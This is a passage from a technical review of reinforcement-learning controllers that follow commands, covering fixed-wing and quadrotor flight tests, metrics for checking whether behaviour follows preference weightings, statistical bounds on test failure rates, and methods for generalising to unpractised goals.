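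Bøhn and colleagues flew the trained policy over two days in September 2021 at an airfield in Norway. The wind was light on the first day and averaged 12.5 metres per second on the second, about 70 per cent of the aircraft's cruising speed. The commands came from a pilot, from an automatic series of step changes, and from the guidance system of ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot, which directed the aircraft round a circle and then a square. The policy followed the guidance system well enough to complete the course, although the system's commands changed continuously and each command in training had stayed fixed for three seconds.

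The controller's main weakness was that the aircraft settled at a roughly constant offset from the commanded angle, which it hadn't done in simulation. Several changes to the training reduced the offset, but none removed it. It did little harm on the square course, because the guidance system detected the aircraft leaving the path and adjusted its commands. Measuring the offset and adding it to the command also compensated for it. A planner that sent a roll angle and assumed the aircraft had reached it would not correct for the offset.

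Bøhn and colleagues compared the policy with ArduPlane's own PID attitude controller. The two responded to step commands at similar speeds, though the PID controller was slightly more aggressive in pitch and didn't have the policy's offset. The policy's control movements were less smooth than the PID controller's, by 2 per cent in the roll test and 44 per cent in the pitch test.

The conditions were not quite equal. The aircraft was damaged after the PID flights, while the learned policy was not in control, so the policy flew with a new wing and some duct tape. Tuning is another reason for caution. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a study of how researchers compare learned and classical controllers for quadrotors, recommends optimizing both for the same task, and Bøhn and colleagues note that tuning could change the PID controller's pitch response. The flights are good evidence that a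 learned policy can follow attitude commands about as well as a standard autopilot, but they are too few and too uneven to rank the two.

The team reached this result after several rounds of flying and retraining. In the first flights, the aircraft oscillated so badly that the team had to halve the policy's outputs to keep it in the air. The cause was mostly delay. The team had trained the policy with a delay of 10 milliseconds, the estimated figure for the real control system, but a policy trained with 100 milliseconds flew almost without oscillation. The aircraft also responded more slowly to commands to roll left than to roll right, although the training commands were symmetrical. The simulator had exaggerated the twisting effect of the propeller, and the policy had learned to counteract it. After the team retrained the policy without that effect, the response was more even.

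Other fixed-wing flights tested narrower commands or a different kind of learning. Shukla, Benyamen and colleagues trained a policy on a simple linear model to maintain cruising speed and altitude, then tested it in 15 flights (*Reinforcement Learning-Based Evolving Flight Controller for Fixed-Wing Uncrewed Aircraft*, 2025). A controller that keeps learning in flight has flown on a Cessna Citation II, a small passenger jet. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first such demonstration for its category of aircraft. Because this controller adapts as it flies, we can infer little from its success about how a fixed network will respond to an unfamiliar command.

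### A racing drone with an adjustable thrust limit

Bauersfeld and colleagues gave their racing quadrotor a limit as its command, namely the maximum thrust as a multiple of the drone's weight. This ratio, *T*, determines how sharply the drone can turn. If it tilts until the vertical part of its thrust only just supports its weight, the sideways acceleration is

√(T² − 1) × g.

That comes to about 1.2 g at a ratio of 1.6 and 4.4 g at 4.5, the highest ratio this drone's motors can deliver. Bauersfeld and colleagues trained policies for limits between 1.6 and 4.5 on a complicated course called Split-S, then compared several ways of feeding the command into the network.

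**Concatenation** appends the command to the observations. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a given change in the command shifts that sum by the same amount whatever the drone is doing. Later layers have to turn that shift into a different way of flying.

A network with **separate heads** has a shared first part and several output parts, and the command selects which output part to use. This suits a few distinct commands, such as left, right and straight on at a junction. For a continuous limit, the designer first has to divide the range into steps.

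**Feature-wise linear modulation** (FiLM) uses the command to adjust the numbers that pass between two layers. If *h* is one of those numbers and *c* is the command, the next layer receives

h′ = a(c) × h + b(c),

where the network learns how to compute *a* and *b* from the command, with a separate pair for each number. Suppose *h* is 0.8 when the next gate is far to the left. A low thrust limit might give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.1, so the next layer receives 0.3. A high limit might give 1.2 and 0.1, so it receives 1.06. The command can therefore change directly how strongly the drone reacts to the gate. Bauersfeld and colleagues also built an augmented version that uses FiLM and feeds the command into the policy directly as well.

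They compared each network with specialists, policies trained for a single limit, at 14 settings in simulation:

| Network | Average extra lap time | Largest extra lap time | Completed the course at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 2.63% | 3.52% | No |
| Concatenation, command in steps | 3.25% | 5.98% | No |
| Separate heads | 3.23% | 4.23% | No |
| FiLM | 2.80% | 3.64% | Yes |
| Augmented FiLM | 0.54% | 1.62% | Yes |
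| Augmented FiLM, command in steps | 3.82% | 4.69% | No |

Only the two FiLM networks with a continuous command completed the lap at a setting of 1.6, which leaves little spare thrust. The other four hit the ground, even though 1.6 was within their training range. Crashed laps have no time, so the average lap times for these four can include only the settings at which they finished.

The advantage of 0.54 per cent over the rest is less certain than it looks, because each entry in the table is the best of three training runs. In a separate test of network sizes, augmented FiLM averaged 2.09 per cent over three runs at the size the team adopted, and 5.14 per cent at half that size. Chance variation between training runs can therefore be as large as the difference between some of these designs. Ordinary FiLM, for instance, was slightly slower than concatenation, and its clearer advantage was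 that it completed the course at the lowest limit.

On a simple square course, the augmented network beat the specialists by an average of 4.6 per cent, so specialists don't always set the best possible standard. Bauersfeld and colleagues suggest that the network learned to fly better by combining experience from different thrust limits.

On the Split-S course with the real drone, augmented FiLM was 1.91 per cent slower than the specialists on average and 6.98 per cent slower at worst. Concatenation was 4.52 per cent slower on average and 10.43 per cent slower at worst. The methods ranked in the same order as in simulation, but the gaps were larger.

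The real lap times also give some idea of how much the command changed:

| Lap time in seconds | Limit 4.5 | Limit 3.6 | Limit 2.7 | Limit 1.8 | Limit 1.45 | Limit 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-8 course | 2.93 | 3.10 | 3.50 | 4.59 | 5.44 | 6.52 |
| Square course | 3.22 | 3.26 | 3.27 | 4.31 | not given | not given |

On the figure-8 course, every reduction in the limit made the drone noticeably slower. On the square course, lowering the limit from 4.5 to 2.7 added only 0.05 seconds. Extra thrust may not be much use on that course, or the policy may not have exploited it, and lap times alone don't show which.

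Lap times have a more serious drawback as a measure of whether a drone obeys its thrust limit. The limit is only a penalty in the reward, so a drone that exceeded it would probably be faster. The experiments measured speed and viewing direction, but the reported results don't include how often thrust exceeded the commanded limit.

The figure-8 flight at 1.13 shows that a conditioned policy can race with only 13 per cent more thrust than the aircraft needs to hover. It doesn't establish that the policy can extrapolate, because training on that course may have included 1.13. Bauersfeld and colleagues give a range of 1.6 to 4.5 for the Split-S course but don't state one for the figure-8.

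In another experiment, the command was a viewing direction, given as an angle from the next gate. This is useful for a drone that navigates by camera and needs to keep a landmark or an opponent in view. The augmented network kept the heading error low across the range of commanded angles, in simulation and on the real drone, with no visible loss of speed. A policy trained only to look at the next gate couldn't respond to the command, so its error was large at every angle except zero.

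### Quadrotor flights since 2025

Recent flights of command-following quadrotors have mostly used positions, attitudes or moving targets as commands. In *Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025), a real quadcopter accurately followed attitude commands of up to about 30 degrees. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (2025) compares policies given the same sequence of position commands in simulation and on a real drone. Their performance matched, but the motors settled at equal thrusts in simulation and at unequal ones in reality, possibly because the real drone's weight was unevenly distributed.

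*RAPTOR* (2025) tests whether one policy can follow commands on many vehicles. The policy tracked moving targets on ten real quadrotors and two simulated ones, adapting to each as it flew. Its error was slightly larger than that of a policy trained for a single drone.

Two other flown policies followed kinds of path that they had not been trained on. The policy in *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked non-smooth paths. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) used a drone whose rotors tilt, so it can hover at an angle. Its policy was trained only to reach fixed positions and orientations, but it flew a three-dimensional figure-of-eight five times while changing its orientation. Model-based control remained better for precise tracking.

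These successes are less surprising given that a moving target is a series of fixed targets, each close to the last. The policy may be able to approach each of them, but it has no information about where the target will go next. *RAPTOR* suggests that this is the main limit on how well its own policy tracks fast paths.

Speed limits are still often built in during training. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) trained separate policies for limits of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second and for no limit. It used the 4-metre-per-second limit for its main results because real-world performance declined at higher speeds.

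Some of the work on goals and limits has been tested only in simulation. *GCImOpt* (2026) trains small networks to imitate optimal trajectories to commanded goals for several systems, including a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Preparing the data and training the policy takes less than an hour, but the paper leaves tests on real hardware for future work. *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024) simulates a pilot who commands pitch rates from −10 to 25 degrees per second and a controller meant to keep the wing's angle to the airflow within a safe limit. At 25 degrees per second, the largest command in training, obeying the pilot conflicts with protecting the aircraft.

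None of the controllers in these flights took a weighting of objectives as a command. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) come close in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. They trained a policy on several competing objectives and flew it on quadrotors among moving obstacles, but they sought the best policy for one chosen trade-off, so a different trade-off requires another training run.

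## Measuring whether behaviour follows the command

The racing drone's lap times measured how well it flew under each thrust limit but not whether it stayed within the limit. Tests of preference-conditioned policies have a similar weakness. The usual scores rate the set of outcomes a policy produces, and three of the four most common ones do not depend on which weighting produced which outcome.

### Four common scores

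Suppose testers fly each of three policies at time weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, with the remaining weight on fuel. They rescale each objective from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The obedient policy saves more time as the weight on time rises. The fixed policy flies the same good compromise at every weighting. The reversed policy produces the same three outcomes as the obedient one, but with the outcomes for time weights 0 and 1 swapped.

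| | Obedient | Fixed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and fuel scores at time weight 0 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| Time and fuel scores at time weight 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Time and fuel scores at time weight 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected utility (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
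| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

*Hypervolume* is the size of the region that the policy's outcomes dominate, measured from a reference point, here (0, 0). The fixed policy covers a 0.8 by 0.8 square, with an area of 0.64. The obedient policy covers three overlapping rectangles that together cover an area of 0.48. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that the result depends on the reference point and the normalization, and that hypervolume favours outcomes in the middle of the range.

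*Sparsity* measures the gaps between outcomes. For each objective, the testers put the outcomes in order and square the gaps between neighbours. They add up the squares for all objectives and divide by one less than the number of outcomes. A low score normally means that the operator has finely spaced options, but a policy that barely changes its behaviour also gets a low score. (With exactly one outcome the formula divides by zero. On real flights, small variations would produce several outcomes almost on top of one another, and a score near zero.)

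For each weighting, *expected utility* takes the highest weighted sum among all the policy's outcomes, then averages these sums over the weightings. The reversed policy therefore gets credit at a time weight of 1 for the fast flight it made at a time weight of 0. If the testers counted only the outcome each command produced, the reversed policy's average would fall to 0.33. The fixed policy would still get 0.80, the same as the obedient one.

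*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the weighting and the vector of returns, and equals 1 when the two are proportional. It detects the reversed policy but gives the fixed policy a fairly high score of 0.80. It also doesn't show which objective's return is too high relative to its weight. For example, at equal weights, the outcomes (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) both score 0.84.

### Three games and two policies that cannot see the weighting

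In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that these scores can be misleading in the same way for trained policies. They used three video games with three objectives each. In Tetris, the policy earns reward for dropping pieces quickly, clearing several lines at once and rotating pieces. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid. They gain reward by eating food or the remains of other snakes and lose it by colliding. MOBA is a simplified battle game between two teams of five. Players gain reward for earning experience and destroying enemy towers, and lose it for dying.

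In each game, the group trained 30 policies with each of three methods. The methods were multi-objective PPO with the weighting as an input, the same algorithm without that input, and ordinary PPO, which adds the rewards into one number. The group picked the best runs by game performance and by return at equal weights, then tested them on 30 batches of episodes. For the conditioned policy, each batch used one of 30 evenly spaced weightings. A useful score should at least distinguish the conditioned policy from the other two, since only it can respond to a command.

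| Game | Policy | Hypervolume | Sparsity (thousandths) | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Ordinary PPO | 1.330 | 0.4 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| MOBA | Multi-objective, no weighting input | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| MOBA | Multi-objective, conditioned | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | Ordinary PPO | 1.168 | 0.5 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| Snake | Multi-objective, no weighting input | 0.310 | 0.4 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
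| Snake | Multi-objective, conditioned | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | Ordinary PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| Tetris | Multi-objective, no weighting input | 0.118 | 0.0 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| Tetris | Multi-objective, conditioned | 0.428 | 23.4 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

Ordinary PPO had the highest hypervolume in MOBA and Snake, although it isn't given the weighting. In MOBA it almost reached the maximum, which is 1.1³, or 1.331, because the three objectives are scaled from 0 to 1 and the reference point is 0.1 below the worst values. To come that close, at least one of its outcomes must have been within about a tenth of the best observed value on all three objectives at once. The objectives in MOBA probably conflict very little, since a team that is winning also gains experience and stays alive.

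Ordinary PPO had the highest expected utility in the same two games. Cosine similarity was tied in Snake and only slightly higher for the conditioned policy elsewhere. The conditioned policy's sparsity was at least ten times that of the others, but high sparsity is normally a fault. It also shows only that the outcomes were spread out, not that they matched the weightings.

The group proposes *rank correlation* instead, calculated separately for each objective. The testers rank the weightings by the weight on that objective, rank the outcomes by the return on it, and measure how well the two rankings agree. Spearman's version, which the group used, runs from 1 for perfect agreement through 0 for no relation to −1 for exactly the opposite order. It is undefined for a policy whose returns never change. The conditioned policy's results were:

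| Game | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing lines, 0.87 | Dropping quickly, 0.73 | Rotating, 0.70 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience, 0.74 | Staying alive, 0.52 | Destroying towers, 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoiding collisions, 0.96 | Eating food, −0.16 | Eating remains, −0.66 |

In Tetris, the policy followed all three weights fairly well. When the command changed halfway through one game, from dropping pieces and clearing lines to rotation alone, the policy soon rotated pieces much more often.

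In Snake, the agent earned a lower return from eating remains when that objective had a higher weight. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design. Another possible cause is that the weights must sum to one, so more weight on eating remains leaves less for avoiding collisions. The snake may then die sooner and have less time to eat.

These correlations come from runs the group chose for playing well, so they don't show how much controllability varies between training runs. A developer would need to know that before relying on a single run.

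### What rank correlation misses

A rank correlation ignores the size of each change. Suppose the time weight rises from 0 to 1 in four equal steps. One policy shortens the trip by two and a half minutes at each step, from 70 minutes to 60, and another by six seconds, from 70 minutes to 69.6. Both score 1, but the second gives the operator almost no control. The slope that *One Policy, Many Styles* calls "response" would distinguish the two. A graph of return against weight is better because it also shows plateaus. De las Heras Molins and colleagues found that some objectives stopped responding once their weight passed a certain value.

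Averaging can also hide rare failures. In Tetris, each of the 30 outcomes was an average over 2,048 episodes. If an aeroplane ignored its command on one flight in a hundred and arrived ten minutes late, the average trip would lengthen by only six seconds. Such a small change would seldom alter the order of the outcomes.

With three or more objectives, even a perfect policy can have a correlation below 1. With weights of 0.4 on time and 0.6 on noise, the best flight may be a long detour around a village, while with 0.3 on time and 0.7 on fuel, it may go straight there. The first flight then arrives later despite its higher weight on time, even though the policy followed both commands. A modest correlation is therefore a reason to look at the individual flights, but it doesn't prove that the policy failed to follow its commands.

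The *ordering score* in *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark in which policies allocate a simulated city's resources, is also based on Spearman's correlation. The benchmark raises the weight on one objective from 0 to 1 in steps and picks the other weights at random. It rescales the correlation to a range of 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relation, and averages the results over all objectives. This tests each weight across its whole range, but the average can hide an objective whose weight the policy follows backwards. The three correlations from Snake would average 0.52 on this scale, which would suggest that the policy hardly responds to the weights, even though it followed one almost perfectly and another backwards.

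On the benchmark's largest problems, which have 100 kinds of demand and 100 resources, better coverage came with weaker obedience to the command. On one of them, a standard network had a hypervolume of 7.9 million and an ordering score of 0.82. A network designed for graphs raised the hypervolume to 33.7 million, but its ordering score was 0.54, equivalent to an average rank correlation of only 0.08. The trade-off was milder on the other two large problems.

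*GraphAllocBench* also measures the share of a policy's outcomes that are not dominated by another of its outcomes. On one problem with five objectives, Pareto set learning achieved 99 per cent of the ideal hypervolume, but only 22 per cent of its outcomes were non-dominated. For most weightings, a different command would have improved at least one objective without worsening any. But a policy that always produced the same outcome would score 100 per cent, so this measure doesn't show whether behaviour follows the command either.

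### Errors and tolerances for goal commands

A goal is easier to check than a weighting because testers can compare the result with the target. *Tracking error* measures the difference over time, often as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared error. Testers usually leave out the first moments after a command, before the machine has had time to respond. For example, *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025) gives a four-legged robot each velocity command for two seconds and ignores the first 0.7 seconds.

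A test report should include the largest error as well as the root mean square error. A flight with a constant heading error of 2 degrees has a root mean square error of 2 degrees, and so does a flight that holds the heading perfectly for 99 per cent of the time and is 20 degrees off for the rest. The second flight is much more dangerous near other traffic.

A *success tolerance* turns the error into a pass or a fail, and its details can affect the result as much as the policy does. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts a run as successful if the robot's average forward speed is within 15 per cent of the command. A robot that keeps lurching between half and one and a half times the commanded speed could pass, because its average is right. The required duration also matters. Gong and colleagues found that the success rate in VVC-Gym fell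 when the command had to be held for longer.

Tracking error also reveals a fault that rank correlation would miss. In *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a small humanoid received speed commands that rose and fell in a smooth wave. It followed the rhythm but moved less than commanded, so its speeds could be in nearly the right order and still be wrong. Near ledges, it sometimes ignored the command to stay upright. An operator might welcome that, but a test should record it separately from ordinary tracking error because the remedy is different.

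### Maps of success

Errors and success rates are most useful when testers report them for each part of the command range. *MAPL* (2026) does this for a walking robot at commanded speeds from 0.4 to 1 metre per second. The errors of one of the rival methods grew rapidly with commanded speed, both on flat ground and among obstacles, which a single average would have hidden.

A success map extends the idea to the whole goal space. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, drew complete maps for policies that move one square at a time on small grids. On an open 8 by 8 grid, each of the 64 goals has 63 possible starts, so a full test takes 4,032 runs. The policy was allowed 16 moves per run, and no two squares are more than 14 moves apart.

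The average success rate over 20 trained policies was 44 per cent, and individual policies ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. One policy succeeded from every start when given a goal near the centre, from few starts when given the goal diagonally next to it, and from none when given a goal at the edge.

The maps also explain the failures. Because the policy always makes the same move from the same square, every run ends either at the goal or in a loop elsewhere. Dash counted how many of the squares next to each goal led into it. If none did, no run could succeed. In the main experiment, Dash flagged a goal as prone to failure if half or fewer of its neighbouring squares led into it. This rule found 93 per cent of the goals with a success rate below 25 per cent, and 92 per cent of the goals it flagged had a rate that low.

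Across all of Dash's experiments, most starts led to the goal in 17 per cent of the maps, where the average success rate was 94 per cent. In another 54 per cent, most starts ended in a loop away from the goal, and the average success rate was 7 per cent. Each policy had only 500 practice episodes, so better-trained ones may miss far fewer goals.

Larger tasks show similar patterns. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports results for each goal in the game Craftax, many of which its policies never achieved. Gong, Yang and colleagues report in *Improving the Continuity of Goal-Achievement Ability via Policy Self-Regularization* that success on goals close to an achievable one typically falls below 60 per cent, on tasks that include commanded aircraft velocities.

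If an aeroplane is tested on 36 headings, an average success rate of 97 per cent could mean that it fails occasionally on every heading, or that it always succeeds on 35 and never on the other. A planner could avoid the one bad heading if a map of the results showed it, whereas occasional failures on every heading would need a monitor or more training.

### How many flights a test needs

A full map quickly becomes large. With 36 headings, 10 speeds, 10 climb angles and 11 weightings of time against fuel, there are

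36 × 10 × 10 × 11 = 39,600

combinations. At 40 seconds each, flying every combination once would take 440 hours. It would still leave out most starting states and winds, and one flight says little about a combination that fails only sometimes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) puts the requirement at about 100 real trials to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points. For the 36 headings alone, that would be 3,600 flights.

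Random sampling is cheaper if the operator only needs an overall failure rate. If a fraction *p* of commands fail, the chance that *n* independently drawn commands all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the same formula for tests without failures. For 300 successful commands, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.99 per cent on the failure rate. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uses a slightly stricter convention and calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 83.2 per cent.

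At a failure rate of 1 per cent, almost 400 of the 39,600 combinations would still fail, and they could all be close together. If the aeroplane always failed at one particular heading and speed, whatever the climb angle and weighting, one in 360 combinations would fail, and a test of 300 random commands would have a 43 per cent chance of missing them all.

The bound also applies only to commands drawn in the same way as those in the test. An overall failure rate of 0.9 per cent is within the bound, but if all the failures occur at the steepest of the ten climb angles, 9 per cent of those climbs fail. An operator who mostly commands the steepest climbs will see a failure rate close to 9 per cent.

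The test flights must be independent too. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses this kind of bound to certify learned policies, draws a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode. That is easy in a simulator, but *Physical AI* notes that trials on real robots may share an operator or a setup, or follow one another without a break. Three hundred commands flown with one aeroplane on a calm afternoon therefore provide much less evidence about other aeroplanes and windy days than the formula suggests.

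The map is most practical to make in simulation. At the speed reported for NeuralPlane, a million simulated aircraft could each complete a 40-second flight of 400 steps in 80 seconds, not counting the time to run the policy. Testing all 39,600 combinations 100 times would take under six minutes. Real flights can concentrate on the areas of the map where the policy performs poorly, with a separate random sample to estimate the overall failure rate. Recording the size of each error also reduces the number of flights needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison in which establishing a difference between policies took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

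Weightings need a different pass criterion. Testers can simulate each flight twice with the same start, goal and gusts, but put a higher weight on saving fuel the second time. The pair passes if fuel use falls by at least a chosen amount, such as 2 per cent. If 300 randomly drawn pairs all pass, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the share of such pairs that would fail. This test catches very small changes in fuel use and rare failures, which a rank correlation can hide. Testers still need to examine each failed pair, because in some situations saving more fuel may not be worth the delay at either weighting.

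## Goals between and beyond those practised

Interpolation can fail even between almost identical commands. Gong and colleagues found that success rates near achievable goals were typically below 60 per cent. In principle, a policy that can turn an aeroplane right by 30 degrees should also be able to turn it by 30.1. If the tolerance is one degree, it can fly the same way for both commands, because any turn that ends within 0.9 degrees of 30 also counts as reaching 30.1.

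### Keeping neighbouring goals close

Gong and colleagues consider a policy that reuses its 30-degree turn for a command of 30.1 degrees, and prove that such reuse guarantees a minimum return. But the copied turn is not the best possible one, and copying stops working as the goals get further apart, since a turn of exactly 30 degrees misses a goal of 32. The actions therefore have to change with the goal, but if they change too much, the policy replaces a manoeuvre that works with one that may fail.

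The usual training objective contains nothing that enforces this balance, so the group adds a penalty:

max( D[π(· | s, g), π(· | s, g + ε)], β ).

Here D measures how much the action probabilities for a goal *g* differ from those for a neighbouring goal *g* + ε, and β is a margin. If β is 0.1 and the difference is 0.5, training pushes the two sets of probabilities together until the difference falls to 0.1. Below that, the penalty is constant and so has no effect, and the policy can still treat the two goals slightly differently. D³PO applies a similar idea to neighbouring weightings.

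Gong and colleagues added the penalty to PPO, SAC and hindsight replay, and tested it on two robot-arm tasks (reaching a point and pushing an object) and on the fixed-wing velocity task from VVC-Gym. With the penalty, the policies' actions and returns became more similar for neighbouring goals. Total reward also rose, and the success rate near achievable goals rose to well above 60 per cent. They leave the worst cases to future work.

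Some neighbouring goals also require very different flights. An aeroplane heading north should turn right to reach heading 179 and left to reach heading 181. A penalty on differences discourages that switch and could encourage a compromise that reaches neither heading. VVC-Gym avoids this problem because its commands stop at 170 degrees on either side.

### From a semicircle to a full circle

Goals outside the training range are harder than those between practised goals, because the policy has practised nothing beyond them. Yang and colleagues made an early systematic study of such goals in 2023, using policies that learn only from recordings.

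The first experiment used a point in a plane that can move at most one unit along each axis per step. In the recordings, the paths and goals lay mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lay around the whole of that circle and a second one of radius 20. Moving towards the goal works in every case, so a policy that learned this rule from the upper half would succeed everywhere.

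Whether a policy learned the rule depended on the method and the data. Plain imitation generalized well from clean expert recordings but copied the noise in poor ones. DDPG with hindsight replay overestimated the value of actions missing from the recordings and followed odd paths. A *pessimistic* method, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, stayed in the upper half when it learned from clean expert data. Pessimism, a common precaution when a policy can't try out its actions, also discouraged the movements the new goals required. Weighted imitation, which copies the better recorded actions more strongly, worked consistently across the datasets.

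The group then built a benchmark of 26 simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand. Nine used familiar starts and goals, and 17 moved the start, the goal or both into a region missing from the recordings. Their own method, GOAT, is a form of weighted imitation. Its success rates, averaged over five training runs with 200 goals per task, were:

| Task and region in the recordings | Familiar | New goal | New start | Both new |
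|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, right side | 100.0% | 99.0% | – | – |
| Reaching, near | 100.0% | 97.6% | – | – |
| Pushing, right side | 95.9% | 69.3% | 76.0% | 61.1% |
| Pushing, near | 92.0% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 50.8% |
| Picking up, right side | 97.3% | 88.6% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| Picking up, low | 99.8% | 71.9% | – | – |
| Sliding, right side | 79.0% | 41.3% | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Sliding, near | 76.9% | 29.0% | – | – |
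| Hand reaching, near | 71.9% | 38.4% | – | – |

Success averaged 90.3 per cent on familiar tasks and 67.9 per cent on unfamiliar ones. It fell very little for reaching, probably because reaching resembles the moving point, where one rule covers every goal. Sliding a puck to a distant target requires a push of the right strength, and strengths that the arm never practised are hard to infer. In the four groups that varied both the start and the goal, success averaged 91 per cent on familiar tasks, 75 per cent with a new start, 67 per cent with a new goal and 63 per cent with both.

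Performance on familiar goals was a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar ones. GoFAR, another weighted-imitation method, succeeded on 83.3 per cent of familiar goals, seven points behind GOAT, but on 40.5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Plain imitation succeeded on 59.5 per cent of familiar goals and 21.7 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested only familiar goals would therefore see little difference between GOAT and GoFAR.

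Yang and colleagues also built GOAT up from plain imitation, one part at a time. Hindsight relabelling raised success on the 17 unfamiliar tasks from 21.7 to 28.8 per cent. Giving more weight to actions that did better than expected raised it to 53.1, the largest gain. Discarding the weakest actions and averaging several value networks raised it to 63.4, and giving extra weight to state–goal pairs on which the networks' estimates differed raised it to 67.9. A change in how the value networks learn then added three points on average, but lowered success on two of the hardest tasks, distant sliding and distant hand reaching.

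### A bound that explains more than it guarantees

The design of GOAT comes from a theorem about the return a policy loses, compared with an expert, when the starts and goals change. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × [ imitation error + expert gap + shift + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m) ],

where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step.

The *imitation error* is the difference between the policy's actions and those of a stand-in expert that GOAT makes by reweighting the recorded actions. The *expert gap* is the difference between this stand-in and the real expert. The *shift* measures how much the mixture of starts and goals in the test differs from the mixture in training. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. The last term covers the error from having only *m* training examples, and grows with |Π|, the number of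 policies the network could represent.

With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the factor multiplying the four terms is 2 / 0.01², or 20,000. No policy can lose more than 100, which is the return from earning 1 at every step forever, so the bound is informative only if the four terms add up to less than 0.005. If every test goal lies outside the training range, the shift term alone gives a bound of 40,000. Even if the other three terms were zero, the bound would be informative only if no more than one test command in 400 came from outside the range.

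The theorem is more useful as a guide to design. Better weights on the recorded actions reduce the expert gap, and relabelling supplies more examples. Yang and colleagues also prove that, when the commands aren't known in advance, training evenly on all starts and goals gives the smallest worst-case shift. GOAT therefore puts extra weight on unfamiliar pairs of start and goal. But reweighting can only help with pairs that the recordings contain, so a region with no recorded flights still gets no weight.

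The shift also depends only on how much the practised and tested goals overlap, not on how far apart they are. If an aeroplane practised headings up to 90 degrees, a test at 91 increases the shift just as much as a test at 180. To explain why one test should be easier than the other, a designer has to assume something about how the right behaviour changes beyond the practised goals.

### Building in rotation

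One such assumption is rotational symmetry. If a robot pushes a block north across a table, turning the whole scene by 90 degrees gives the right way to push it east. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition exactly. For every rotation R, the chance of moving from one state to another must stay the same when R rotates both states and the action, and the reward must stay the same when R rotates the state, action and goal. The best policy then satisfies

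π*(Rs, Rg) = R π*(s, g).

The rotation applies only to horizontal quantities. Vertical movement and the opening of the gripper stay as they were.

Their networks have this property built in for eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. Each of the critic's two encoders outputs groups of eight numbers. Rotating the scene by 45 degrees moves every number one place along its group in both outputs, so the dot product still pairs the same numbers and the critic's score doesn't change. The policy network works similarly, except that its horizontal action rotates with the scene.

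The group trained policies on targets in one quarter of the workspace and tested them on targets in all four. The simulated arm had to push an object in one task and pick it up and place it in the other. The symmetric networks did better than ordinary contrastive ones and varied less between training runs, but both did worse than when trained on the whole workspace. With perfect symmetry, practice in one quarter should carry over fully to equivalent cases in the others. One possible reason for the drop is that the arm's base does not rotate with the goal. Another is that a policy learns less from narrower practice.

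Symmetry also improved learning from scarce data. With five recorded demonstrations of reaching, the symmetric policy succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 57 per cent. With ten, the rates were 97 and 90 per cent. An ordinary contrastive network did best on a task where the goal varied little. Tangri and colleagues would expect this, because rotation adds few useful examples in such a task.

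### Describing a goal by travel times

Another approach changes the description of the goal that the policy receives. In *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), Park, Mann and Levine replace a goal's coordinates with a list of how long it takes to get there from every other state:

φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(s_K, g)].

For heading 355, the list would include a short time from 350, a short time from 0 and a long time from 180. The list would be the same if an engineer wrote the heading as −5, because it depends on how the aircraft moves and not on how anyone records its position.

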